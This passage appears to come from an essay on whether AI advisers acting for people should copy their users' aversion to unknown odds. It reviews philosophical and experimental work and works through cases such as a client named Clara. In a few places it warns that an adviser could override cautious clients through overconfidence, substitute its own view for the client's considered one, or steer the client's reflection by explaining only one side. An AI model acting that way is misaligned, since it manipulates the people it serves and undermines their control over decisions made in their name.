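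Whether an AI system should copy its user's ambiguity aversion depends on its role. A proxy agent represents its user, as an executor represents someone who has died, and should act as the user would. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is fairly clearly a proxy. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results. Its developer sets its attitude to risk, perhaps offering a few versions, much as a pension plan offers conservative and aggressive funds.

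In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the case for deferring to a person's caution depends largely on whether she values caution itself or uses it only as a method of getting other things she wants. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. The client has still lost something if she cares about not having her savings gambled, but not if her caution was only a method of getting money. The usual reasons for respecting a person's values apply to caution that she values for itself, but if caution is only a method, an adviser can serve all her goals by another one. Thoma compares caution of this second kind to a habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for you wouldn't need to imitate. People may care more about their caution than about a habit like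 that, but even a cautious person might be glad to have an agent who takes more risks.

Ambiguity aversion could be part of what a person values or a method they use to make decisions. On Richard Bradley's account, people value chances for their own sake, so an adviser who swaps known odds for unknown ones takes away something the client values, even if the bet wins. But if someone follows maxmin because their evidence is thin, an adviser with better evidence may not need to.

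Clatterbuck and her co-authors also make an argument based on responsibility. Some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. Clatterbuck's group replies that people and AI systems often act together, and borrows an analogy from Sven Nyholm: an adult who sends a child with a gun to rob a bank and supervises the robbery is accountable for it. A user can accept the result as partly hers if her agent takes the chances she would have taken, but she may fairly disown what it did if it is far more reckless or timid than she is.

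But developers design and often supervise these systems, so they share the responsibility and have reason to limit which attitudes users can choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues list arrangements that run from full deference, through deference within limits, to a single fixed setting. They favour off-the-shelf tools, partly because they doubt that developers can measure users' attitudes well enough to build good proxies.

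### What changes when the odds are unknown

Their report spends about two sentences on ambiguity. It treats ambiguity aversion as a kind of risk aversion, in which an agent dislikes a spread of outcomes when it is unsure of the probabilities. It then discusses another kind, the wish to avoid the worst outcomes.

Their points about representation and responsibility extend easily to ambiguity, because a client can care about unknown odds as much as about known ones. Their evidence on how people choose, and on how to measure it, concerns risk and would need to be repeated for ambiguity. Thoma assumes that the client and the decision-maker agree on the probabilities, but under ambiguity an AI system may know more about the odds than its client, so it may choose differently from her even if it copies her attitude.

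### One client, four policies

Suppose an AI adviser has to choose between two ways for Clara to try to win 1,000 dollars. The first has a known 45% chance of success. The second has an unknown chance, and the best estimate is 50% because nothing suggests that success is more or less likely than failure. Clara's matching probability for a bet like the second is 42%, meaning that she finds it exactly as good as a known 42% chance.

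An adviser that copies Clara's attitude to ambiguity takes the known option, because its 45% chance is higher than the 42% at which she values the unknown one. By the adviser's own estimate, this lowers her chance by five percentage points, which is a loss of 50 dollars on average. By her standards, the known option is three points better.

The adviser could copy the average person. The average matching probability in Dimmock and Kouwenberg's American survey was 48.2%, so the adviser would take the unknown option. This policy doesn't require knowing anything about Clara, but it serves unusual people badly. In the model in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), the loss from an AI that doesn't tailor its actions grows with the square of a person's distance from the average, so people with atypical preferences are less likely to delegate.

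**Copy what Clara would endorse on reflection.** *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI representatives that mirror people's expressed preferences from those that act in people's best interests, even against their immediate preferences. Clara's aversion is worth eight points. If reflection removed more than three of them, she would want the unknown option; otherwise, she would still want the known one. An adviser therefore can't apply this policy until someone decides whether her aversion is a mistake, which the next section discusses. The policy is also easy to abuse, because an adviser that only guesses at Clara's considered view can substitute its own.

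A neutral adviser tells Clara that the unknown option looks better, by 50% to 45%, but that the 50% is close to a guess, and asks which she prefers. It takes the known option if she asks for it and the unknown one if she doesn't answer.

The table shows what happens as the known option gets better, assuming that reflection can weaken Clara's aversion but not strengthen it or turn it into ambiguity seeking.

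| Chance of winning with the known option | Copy Clara | Copy the average person | Clara on reflection | Neutral, no answer from Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 45% | known | unknown | depends | unknown |
| 49% | known | known | depends | unknown |
| 51% | known | known | known | known |

The policies disagree only when the known chance is between 42% and 50%. Outside this range, an adviser that knows roughly how averse Clara is can act without asking her, so the fourth policy is less of a nuisance than it sounds.

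Asking is useful only if the client has time to think. Clatterbuck and her co-authors discuss an Uber test car that alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. They warn developers against asking for last-second approval to escape legal liability, because a rushed click isn't a genuine endorsement.

The adviser may also know more than Clara. The American survey's formula for matching probabilities, m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − α)δ, separates a person's distrust δ of the neutral chance π from the weight α that they put on the worst case. Clara's 42% could come from the survey's typical δ of 0.40 and an α of 0.70. Suppose the adviser has data on many similar options, and its own δ is only 0.10. Combining its δ with her α gives

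0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.48

Clara would have chosen the known option herself, but her attitude favours the unknown one when applied to what the adviser knows. This seems the better way to follow a client, since people consult advisers partly for their knowledge. But it depends on the adviser's confidence being justified, because an overconfident system could override every cautious client while claiming to respect their attitudes.

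### How people choose for others

Studies of how people choose for each other may help show how an AI should act for a client. In *Ambiguity attitudes in decisions for others*, König-Kersting and Trautmann (2016) found that people choosing as agents for someone else showed the familiar pattern of ambiguity aversion for gains of moderate likelihood and ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains, whether or not they were accountable for their choices. *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) found no systematic difference between choosing for oneself and for others when the bets involved losses.

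So people don't become neutral when they choose for someone else, nor do they seem to switch to a principled caution like maxmin. But these results don't show that they follow the other person's attitude, because agents who applied their own would produce the same averages. For choices under risk, Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, who found that people's predictions of what others would choose had relatively little to do with what they chose for them. In some settings agents were more cautious for other people than for themselves, and in other settings they were more daring.

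Human proxies also depart from clear instructions. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) examines AI agents that could speak for patients in advance care planning, where people record their wishes about future treatment. Policy emphasises that proxies should follow those wishes, but human proxies often reinterpret or override them under stress or conflict.

Some of an adviser's caution may come from fear of embarrassment. Levati, Napel and Soraperra (2017), in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, review experiments in which people became more ambiguity averse when their peers watched them choose, or when others would learn the true odds. When researchers made it impossible to make a bad impression, aversion fell significantly. A human adviser who picks the option with known odds may be protecting their own reputation, because a loss on that option is easier to explain. An AI that copied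 such advisers would choose for Clara based on their fear of blame rather than her own attitude to ambiguity.

### Measuring one person's attitude

How well a proxy can act for someone depends on how well it knows them. The strongest recent evidence on how to gain that knowledge again concerns risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, saw a person's past choices, and another saw only the instructions. The researchers then compared the agents' predictions with the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

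The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given written instructions was right 71% of the time. Two past choices were as useful as the written instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the full choice data, so people seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When people chose an agent to delegate to, they also picked the more accurate one no more often than chance would predict, within the margin of error.

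This is encouraging for a proxy that watches what its client does, although it would still get about a quarter of such choices wrong. Asking people to choose between hypothetical gambles has a poor record. Clatterbuck and her co-authors report that different methods of measuring risk aversion can rank the same people differently, and that people underestimate how cautious they will be when the stakes are real and high. They prefer a direct question from a German survey of about 22,000 people, which asks respondents to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. That rating may not also measure ambiguity aversion.

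Even a perfect measurement of Clara's 42% would not be enough to predict her choices at other odds. With her α of 0.70 and δ of 0.40, the formula gives a matching probability of 18% when the neutral chance is 10%. Dev has an α of 1 and a δ of 0.16. His matching probability for the evenly balanced bet is also 42%, but at a neutral chance of 10% it is only 8.4%. If the known option offers a 10% chance, Clara prefers the unknown option and Dev prefers the known one, but an adviser that had asked them only about the even bet would treat them as identical.

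People's scores are also noisy, as the contradictory answers in the American survey showed. If half of the variation in scores is noise, the best estimate of Clara's true matching probability is halfway between her score and the average, at about 45.1%, and the adviser has almost no reason to prefer either option. A sensible adviser would therefore combine a new client's own answers with the average, and give her answers more weight as they accumulate.

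A developer could settle for less precision and offer a few versions of the adviser. One might give up nothing for known odds, another up to three percentage points, and a third up to eight. Clara would probably recognise the third as closest to her own attitude. The developer could also publish how each version had performed. This is close to the off-the-shelf model, except that the client picks the attitude.

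### When principals disagree

Many AI systems act for more than one person. Suppose Clara shares her savings with Tom, who is neutral about ambiguity, so his matching probability is 50%. If the adviser averages this with Clara's 42%, it gets 46% and chooses the option with unknown odds over the one with a known 45% chance. Thoma reports a similar proposal from Tobey Scharding, who holds that a public risk is justifiable if a person with the population's average attitude would accept it.

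Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends the more cautious principle that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume the most risk-averse reasonable one. She infers that a choice for a group should follow its most risk-averse reasonable member, which here would be Clara. Elsewhere she gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need it to fix the seatbelts first and arrive late.

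Clatterbuck and her co-authors object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of depriving them of good chances. Tom can reasonably complain if Clara's caution always wins. Extending the principle to ambiguity makes this problem worse for unlikely gains. Most of the American respondents preferred the unknown odds in those cases, so the most ambiguity-averse member of a group would overrule a majority who wanted the ambiguous option.

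Following people's attitudes can cause trouble even when they all agree. Suppose Clara and her sister both have a matching probability of 42%, and value money in proportion to its amount. They can bet on a ball drawn from the unknown urn, with Clara getting 100 dollars if it is red and her sister getting 100 if it is black, or they can toss a fair coin for 90 dollars. Each sister values the urn bet at 42 dollars and the coin toss at 45, so both prefer the coin. Either way, one sister gets all the money and the other gets nothing, but the urn always pays 100 dollars and the coin always pays 90. An AI that follows their shared preference is therefore certain to leave them 10 dollars poorer in total.

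*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes several proofs that attitudes to risk can create similar conflicts. In this example, the sisters can avoid the conflict by agreeing to share the prize. The urn then gives each of them 50 dollars for certain, which both prefer to the coin. An AI acting for both should look for such a deal before it defers to either. If the prize can't be split, as with a hospital bed, the AI must either overrule both sisters or accept the worse total.

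### One choice or a million

Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a different conflict, between the user and the developer. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But the cautious choice looks unreasonable to a developer whose software will make this decision 100 times. Always choosing the first option is certain to save 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

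In another of her examples, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it changes lanes. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes 200.

The same reasoning seems to count against copying Clara's attitude. If a million clients like her each face her choice, about 450,000 will win if they take the known options and about 500,000 if they take the unknown ones. But Clara chooses only once, and other people's winnings don't compensate her for a bet she didn't want. As Thoma notes, a risk-averse user has no reason to endorse the developer's policy when the outcomes are independent. The total matters more when the public has a stake in it, as with deaths on the road, than when each client is betting her own money. If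 the developer pooled the winnings and paid each client about 500 dollars, Clara would have a good reason to agree.

Thoma's calculations also assume known probabilities and independent cases. If all the unknown options depend on one untested technology, as the purchasing agent's options depended on a single supplier, the developer can no longer be almost certain of doing better by overruling cautious clients. It faces much the same ambiguity as they do, on a larger scale. Copying each client's attitude has an advantage here, because attitudes differ and the clients won't all end up with the same option. A neutral adviser, or one that copied the average person, would choose the untested technology for all million clients.

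### Losses that fall on others

An AI agent has much less reason to follow its client's attitude when other people bear the losses. Suppose a factory owner's agent can hire either a familiar contractor, with a known 5% chance of causing a chemical leak, or a new one. The new contractor's chance is uncertain, but the agent estimates it at 3%. If the owner dislikes unknown odds enough, an agent that follows the owner's attitude will hire the familiar contractor. The neighbours then face a higher estimated risk because of a preference they may not share.

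Clatterbuck and her co-authors propose limits on the attitudes an agent may adopt. They note that caution about one thing can produce recklessness about another. For example, a car serving a passenger who is terrified of being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. For ambiguity, a developer could cap how much estimated safety an agent may give up to get known odds when its choice puts other people at risk. A similar cap could apply to users who seek ambiguity, such as one willing to try an untested process next to a school.

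To set the cap, the developer must decide how to treat the neighbours, who haven't told the agent anything about their attitudes. The developer could use the best estimate of the risk, as a neutral agent would, or the worst plausible estimate. So even an agent that faithfully follows its client needs one of the other two views for the people its client puts at risk.

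## Whether the human preference is considered or a mistake

Copying people's ambiguity aversion makes more sense if they would still endorse it after thinking it over. If they keep choosing the urn with known odds after understanding the bet and hearing the objections, an AI system that serves them has some reason to respect that choice. But if they choose it because they miscalculated or are afraid of looking foolish, the system would be copying an error or a response to a fear it doesn't have.

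Ellsberg's bets can't settle whether the human preference is considered or a mistake, because several respectable theories allow people to pick the known urn. Two recent experiments use bets where the usual theories of ambiguity aversion don't allow that choice.

### Two balls that have to match

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, asked 708 Americans to price bets on two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in an unknown mix. The participant draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn, and wins 3 dollars if the colours match. If p is the share of red balls, the chance of a match is

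p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

The last term can't be negative, so the chance of a match is never below one half. It is 52% if 60% of the balls are red, 62.5% if 75% are, and 100% if all the balls are one colour. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good as the known one, and even a maxmin agent has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. The researchers had picked the number of red balls at random from 0 to 100, which makes the average chance 67%, but they didn't tell participants this.

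To price each bet, participants chose between it and a list of sure sums, rising from 0 to 3 dollars in ten-cent steps.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| One ball from the known urn, on a colour you choose | 50% | 118 cents |
| Two matching balls from the known urn | 50% | 110 cents |
| Two matching balls from the unknown urn | at least 50% | 101 cents |

People quote this experiment as finding that either 45% or 55% of participants preferred the worse bet. Both figures are in the October 2023 text, but they come from different comparisons. About 45% priced the two-ball bet higher with the known urn than with the unknown one. About 55% priced the *one-ball* bet on the known urn above the two-ball bet on the unknown one. The abstract gives the 55% figure, as it did in the earlier draft, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022). The 45% figure is the fairer measure of ambiguity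 aversion because only the urn differs between the two bets. Half of the 17-cent gap between the top and bottom rows comes from having to match two balls, even when the odds are known.

Some of the 45% were probably indifferent between the urns and their prices varied randomly, but the average gap of about 8.6 cents is too large to be explained by chance.

Jabarian and Lazarus argue that misunderstanding isn't the main cause. They asked 179 of the participants to price the two-ball bet for urns with 40 to 60, 60 to 100 and 95 to 100 red balls out of 100. The average prices were 99, 132 and 208 cents, and 147 people priced the urns in the right order, so most could see that a lopsided urn is better. Pricing these urns first didn't make them any keener on the unknown urn afterwards. The researchers conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, even when it can't hurt them.

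Some of their other results make this hard to accept. They told another group of 158 people that a computer would pick the number of red balls at random, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. This bet is not ambiguous, since the chance of a match is a known 67%. People still priced it about as low as the ambiguous version, well below a simple 50% bet. A third group priced a bet on *three* matching balls from the known urn at 98 cents, although it wins only one time in four and is worth 75 cents on average. People who underprice a 67% chance and overprice a 25% one are having trouble with the odds. They may see that an urn full of red balls makes a match certain without seeing that an even mix makes a match least likely.

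The researchers also couldn't rule out that people imagined the two balls coming from separate unknown urns. They think this wouldn't explain the preference, because the chance of a match would still be at least one half if someone had filled both urns by the same procedure. But a cautious person might imagine that one urn is mostly red and the other mostly blue, so the balls would rarely match. Picking the known urn would then be ordinary ambiguity aversion, but about a different bet from the one the researchers offered.

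Whatever the cause, an AI system has no reason to copy this choice. A neutral system would take the unknown urn, and a maxmin system would rate it at least as good as the known one. A system that follows its client would need to know that she still wanted the known urn after seeing the formula. The bet would also be a useful test for language models, since a neutral model that only breaks ties towards stated odds should take the unknown urn here.

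### A coin hidden in the order of the draws

*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) stays closer to the original problem. The known urn has 49 winning balls out of 100, and the unknown urn holds green and yellow balls. Participants see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn before they bet. Before the draws, they must say how they would bet after each of the four possible results.

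Of 27 participants, 13 planned to bet on green if both balls were green, on yellow if both were yellow, and on the known urn if there was one of each. A better plan for the last case is to bet on the colour that came up first. Green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green, whatever the mix, so this bet has a 50% chance of winning, compared with 49% for the known urn. The order of the draws replaces Raiffa's coin, so no one has to toss anything or stick to the result.

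Of the 27 participants, 18 chose a plan that does worse than some other plan whatever the mix of the two colours. Maxmin, the smooth rule and the other standard models rule out this choice. The participants seem to have chosen as people do in the ordinary Ellsberg problem. Of the 17 who picked the known urn after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have picked it with no preview. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore doubt that the standard models explain the ordinary choice either.

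With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. The error is also easy to make and costs little, since the popular plan lowers the chance of winning the 10-dollar prize by at most half a percentage point, which is worth 5 cents. So the experiment is good evidence that people don't work through a maxmin calculation when they pick the known urn, but weaker evidence that they would reject the choice on reflection.

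People can be excused for missing the better plan, because three possible bets after each of four results make 81 plans to compare. A program can compare all of them for every mix. An AI system with any of the standard attitudes to ambiguity would do this and avoid the dominated plans.

### How orderly the choices are

If ambiguity aversion were mostly confusion, people's choices should be less consistent when the odds are unknown than when they are known. Dembo and colleagues found very similar consistency when they compared a three-asset experiment they had reanalysed with an otherwise identical one in which participants knew that each asset paid off with a probability of one third. They measured consistency by how much of every budget they would have to take away before a person's choices stopped contradicting each other, so a score of 0.9 means taking away a tenth.

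Allowing for ambiguity also explains much of how participants choose. If everyone is modelled as maximising expected utility with equal probabilities, 29% of the 154 participants score above 0.9. The share rises to 50% if each person is assigned the better fitting of two models, an alpha-maxmin type of rule or a looser model that keeps the equal probabilities. So for many people the aversion looks like a pattern rather than noise. But the two models split the participants almost evenly, so a large group has no aversion for an AI system to copy. Among the most consistent choosers, the single-probability model does slightly better, with 45% of participants above 0.9 against 40%.

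Kuzmics and colleagues cite four other studies that gave people several related choices. On the whole, few people were consistent, and those who were tended to be neutral about ambiguity. The others weren't necessarily confused, because an ambiguity-averse person might deliberately switch between colours as a hedge.

People can make a choice consistently without endorsing it. A shopper who always misreads the price per kilo, for example, is consistent but mistaken. Finding out whether people endorse a choice requires showing them the case against it.

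### What people choose after hearing the arguments

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people written arguments for and against Savage's sure-thing principle, using Ellsberg's problem and an older one by Maurice Allais, in which all the odds are known. People chose again after reading the arguments, and breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but many theorists took the result as a sign that rationality doesn't require following the principle.

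A much later replication of the Allais part tested 147 people with real money. After choosing, each person read an argument against their own choice. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 then obeyed it, and of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 then broke it, so the number of violations only rose from 60 to 61. The violations became more systematic, with 50 of the 61 now in the direction Allais had defended.

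Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), who also used known odds, got a result more favourable to Savage. They asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then pointed out any conflicts. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, 47% of the people with a conflict changed their choice to fit the rule and 13% gave up the rule. For the sure-thing principle alone, 34% changed their choice, 16% gave up the rule, and about half left the conflict as it was. The method probably favours the rules, since an abstract principle is more appealing when nobody has explained the objections to it.

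For ambiguity itself, the best evidence is the video experiment described earlier. After one video for Raiffa's argument and one against it, 58% of participants took the known 49% chance when they could only imagine tossing a coin, and 23% took it when the experimenter would toss a real one for them. Kuzmics and colleagues use the figures after both videos to sort people roughly into three groups:

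- at least 23% make choices that none of the ambiguity models allow;
- at most 35% (58% minus 23%) make choices that fit ambiguity aversion but not Savage's theory;
- the rest fit Savage's theory.

On this estimate, perhaps a third of people remain averse to ambiguity after some reflection. The estimate is the difference between results from two separate groups of fewer than 61 people each, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

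The reflection was also brief, as the two videos took about five minutes and covered a single argument. Participants did not hear about the pair of swaps that leaves an ambiguity-averse agent poorer whichever ball is drawn, the kind of result Al-Najjar and Weinstein think would embarrass people. Among participants without the real coin, 17% said the videos had made their preference less clear, compared with 3% of those with the coin.

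The arguments people hear strongly affect what they choose. In the version without a real coin, another 44 people watched only the video in favour of Raiffa's argument, and 27% of them took the known chance, less than half the share among those who watched both videos. An AI adviser trying to learn what its client would think on reflection could therefore get the answer it prefers by explaining only one side. It should explain both, and it should probably not treat the client's view after five minutes' thought as final.

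These studies also don't measure the most that people would give up for known odds after reflection, which is what an adviser most needs to know. Clara, the client in the earlier example, gives up eight percentage points, and her adviser has to know whether she would still give up at least five after reflecting. In the video experiment, the known urn was only one point worse than an even chance. Participants showed that they would still give up that point, worth 10 cents on a 10-dollar prize, but we can't tell how many would have given up five.

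### Trouble with compound lotteries

One explanation treats the preference as a failure of arithmetic. Suppose a deck of cards is either 25% red or 75% red, and a fair coin decides which. Your chance of drawing red is

½ × 25% + ½ × 75% = 50%

This is a compound lottery, a lottery whose prize is another lottery, and all its odds are known. Many people nevertheless pay less for it than for a simple 50% bet. In 2007 Yoram Halevy found that the students who did this were largely the same ones who avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn, and suggested that the failure to combine the two stages lay behind the Ellsberg paradox. Other researchers repeated the finding with students and with a representative sample of Americans. In the two-ball experiment, after a correction for noise, the discounts for the ambiguous bet and for a compound lottery had a correlation of 0.95. (Both discounts start from the same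 one-ball price, which may inflate the figure.)

If Halevy is right, people who are good at probability should show neither the error nor ambiguity aversion. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, tested this on 84 professionals at an international congress of actuaries and 125 university students. Participants chose which colour of card to bet on. The table shows how much of a bet's value they would give up, on average, to have a simple 50% bet instead.

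| | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Compound deck (25% or 75% red, known odds) | 2% | 14% |
| Deck with an unknown mix | 19% | 19% |
| Correlation between the two, corrected for noise | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The actuaries handled the compound deck almost perfectly but disliked the unknown deck just as much as the students did. Of the 35 actuaries who weren't neutral about unknown odds, 15 made no error with the compound decks. The groups also differed in age, education and work experience, so training may not fully explain the contrast. But the result is strong evidence that ambiguity aversion can exist without this mistake. It doesn't show that the actuaries had thought the matter through, and some may have brought a habit from a job where they charge more when the odds are unclear.

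A related explanation is that people dislike complicated bets. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) had people choose among a simple lottery, more complex ones with known odds, and one like Ellsberg's unknown urn. They found that aversion to complexity plays an important role separate from ambiguity aversion. Aydogan and colleagues found that attitudes to complexity explained little of the aversion to the unknown deck among the actuaries, but part of it among students.

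Neither reason carries over to an AI system that can do the arithmetic. If a model pays less for a compound lottery than for a simple bet with the same odds, its developer should correct the error, and doing so doesn't override anyone's values. Arithmetic probably isn't why current models pick the known urn, since the reasoning models that Tak and colleagues tested behaved almost like calculators when the odds were known and still picked it. A developer could check by adding a compound lottery to the test. A person can reasonably prefer the simple bet because a longer calculation takes more effort and leaves more room for error. For software, the effort is usually trivial relative to the stakes, and where it isn't, the decision can take the cost of computing into account.

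### Fear of looking foolish

People betting for themselves may share the human adviser's worry that a loss on unknown odds is harder to explain to anyone watching. In 2008, Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker tested whether this worry explains ambiguity aversion. They let participants play for one of two prizes and kept each participant's preference secret, so that onlookers couldn't tell who had won. According to the review by Levati and colleagues, aversion falls significantly when people can't make a bad impression.

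Being watched is unlikely to fully explain the preference for known odds. The respondents in Dimmock and Kouwenberg's survey and in the two-ball experiment answered online, with no audience in the room, and on average they still preferred known odds. Having others present doesn't always make people more cautious, either. Kuzmics and colleagues cite the 2008 study and three others on groups and observation, and say that on the whole group discussion and similar influences push choices towards neutrality. Talking a problem over is closer to reflection than being watched is.

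An AI system has no reputation to protect in the way a nervous adviser does, so it has no reason of its own to share this fear. Its principal might. Take the purchasing agent from earlier, which chooses between a known 48% chance of saving 10 dollars and an unfamiliar option with an estimated 50% chance. The options are worth $4.80 and $5.00. Now suppose that the manager who runs the agent gets a reprimand if the unfamiliar option fails but not if the known one does, and that she would pay a dollar to avoid the reprimand. The unfamiliar option fails half the time, so for her it is worth

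$5.00 − ½ × $1.00 = $4.50

and she is better off with the known one. An agent that is entirely neutral about ambiguity would agree, because the reprimand is a real cost with an estimated probability. Her employer, who pays for the lost savings, would not. If the agent works for the employer, it should take the unfamiliar option and record its estimate beforehand, which also gives the manager something to point to if the option fails.

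Fear of being judged is different from fear of being cheated. Someone may suspect that whoever filled the urn knows more than she does, which is the possibility that motivated the experiment in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* (2024). That suspicion gives her a reason to avoid the urn, and the same reason could apply to software.

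## When someone else sets or hides the odds

If the person who pays the prize also controls the urn, the odds can depend on which bet the bettor chooses, and expecting the worst may be the most accurate forecast. But a rival can get an agent that always expects the worst to turn down a good option just by making that option's odds unclear.

### An opponent who fills the urn

Suppose an AI agent can take a known 45% chance of a prize, or try to win the same prize by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The urn must contain at least 30 balls of each colour. The opponent who pays the prize fills the urn after hearing which colour the agent backs. The opponent puts in only 30 balls of that colour, so the agent's chance of winning the bet is 30% whichever colour it names.

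A maxmin agent assumes 30% and correctly takes the known chance. An agent that estimates a 50% chance because it knows nothing about the mix chooses badly, but the mistake comes from its estimate rather than its neutrality about ambiguity. A neutral agent that understands the game expects few red balls if it bets on red and few black balls if it bets on black, so it also takes the known chance.

This neutral agent has a matching probability of 30% for each colour, so the measure A, proposed earlier for testing language models, would be 40 points even though the agent has no aversion to ambiguity. Ellsberg's contradiction requires both bets to be on the same urn, and here the agent's choice changes what the urn contains. Anyone testing a language model should therefore tell it that the urn has already been filled and that nobody can change the contents.

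The agent can win half the time by tossing Raiffa's coin, but only if the opponent has to fill the urn before hearing the colour and can't predict the toss. A language model that "picks a colour at random" may be predictable, because an opponent could run the same model many times beforehand. If it named red in 90% of runs, the opponent would put in 30 red balls and cut the agent's chance of winning to 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. Using a proper random number generator avoids this.

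| Who fills the urn | Agent's actual chance | Maxmin forecast | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent, after hearing the colour | 30% | 30% | known 45% |
| An opponent, before the agent tosses a coin | 50% | 30% | unknown urn |
| An ally, after hearing the colour | 70% | 30% | unknown urn |

(The maxmin forecast in the second row is for an agent that tosses the coin and then judges the bet it is left with.)

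A neutral agent that doesn't know who fills the urn can still be cautious. If s is the probability that an opponent fills it after hearing the colour, and the agent would otherwise put its chance at 50%, its estimate is

0.3s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − 0.2s

It takes the known 45% chance whenever s is above one quarter.

### Whether people respond to the filler's motives

Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, had some participants fill three-colour urns for others to bet on. Each filler added 20 black or yellow balls, in any mix, to 10 red ones. The bettor then made Ellsberg's two choices, first between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Each winning bet paid 4 euros. A friendly filler earned whatever the bettor earned, while a hostile filler started with 12 euros and lost whatever the bettor won. In a third version, the experimenters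 filled the urn themselves and didn't explain how.

| Who filled the urn | Bettors | Chose the known odds both times |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly participant | 31 | 22.6% |
| A hostile participant | 33 | 48.5% |
| The experimenters | 40 | 57.5% |

The first two rows make sense as play in a game. Someone who takes the known odds both times wins one prize on average, whatever the filler does. Someone who backs black both times wins between two thirds of a prize and one and a third, depending on how many balls are black. It is therefore sensible to back a colour when the filler is an ally, and to retreat to the known odds when the filler is an opponent. (The allies did try to coordinate, but they often picked different colours.)

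Bettors had the same information about the urn's possible contents in all three versions, so a maxmin agent with a fixed range of probabilities would choose the same way each time. Dominiak and Duersch infer from the third row that people treat the usual Ellsberg experiment as a game against the experimenter. That is plausible, but it relies on finding no significant difference between groups of 33 and 40 people. *Interactive Ellsberg tasks* (2019), the journal version, makes a more careful claim in its abstract, that at least a quarter of subjects saw the situation as interactive and the others behaved as ambiguity models predict.

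### Bets on which others know more

An opponent who can't change what is in the urn can still exploit you if they know what is in it. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, and is equally likely to contain 30 or 70 red ones. A ticket that pays 100 dollars on red is then worth 50 dollars on average. A stranger who has looked inside offers you that ticket for 45 dollars. If there were 70 red balls, the ticket would be worth 70 dollars and the stranger wouldn't sell it. You can therefore infer that there are 30 red balls and that the ticket is worth 30 dollars. You should also refuse a ticket on black at the same price, because the stranger would offer it only if there were 30 black balls.

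You have only applied Bayes' rule to the fact that someone made the offer, though an observer might call this ambiguity aversion. You don't need to be sure that the stranger has looked. If there is an even chance that they have, and a stranger who hasn't looked would sell anyway, the ticket is worth about 43 dollars. Stephen Morris showed in 1997 that people with ordinary single probabilities may refuse both sides of a bet when others have private information.

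The experimenter in Ellsberg's bets usually knows the mix of colours in the urn. But if the experimenter offers everyone the same bets and lets them choose the colour, the offer reveals nothing about that mix. People who avoid the urn out of the same caution would then be misapplying a habit that is useful elsewhere, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspected.

The economist Daniel Chen tested this explanation in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* by having participants create the ambiguity for each other. In the first experiment, 418 people in Zurich each sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. For each person, the winning symbol was the one that most of the others sent. Participants then said how much they valued four bets, each with a prize of 4 euros: heads on a fair coin, tails on a fair coin, and each of the two symbols. They received the bet they valued most. Nobody,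 including the experimenter, knew the odds of the symbol bets.

With ties divided equally, about 78% of participants valued a symbol bet most. (Chen counts 14 of the 16 sessions as favouring the symbols, but the charts in the version with the appendix show them ahead in all 16.)

The second experiment was closer to Ellsberg's. Each of 146 people had a virtual urn with one ball for every other participant in the session, marked with the symbol that participant had sent. They chose between betting on a ball from this urn and betting on a publicly announced coin toss, again for 4 euros. About 60% chose the urn, ranging from 50% to 68% across the five sessions. Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent.

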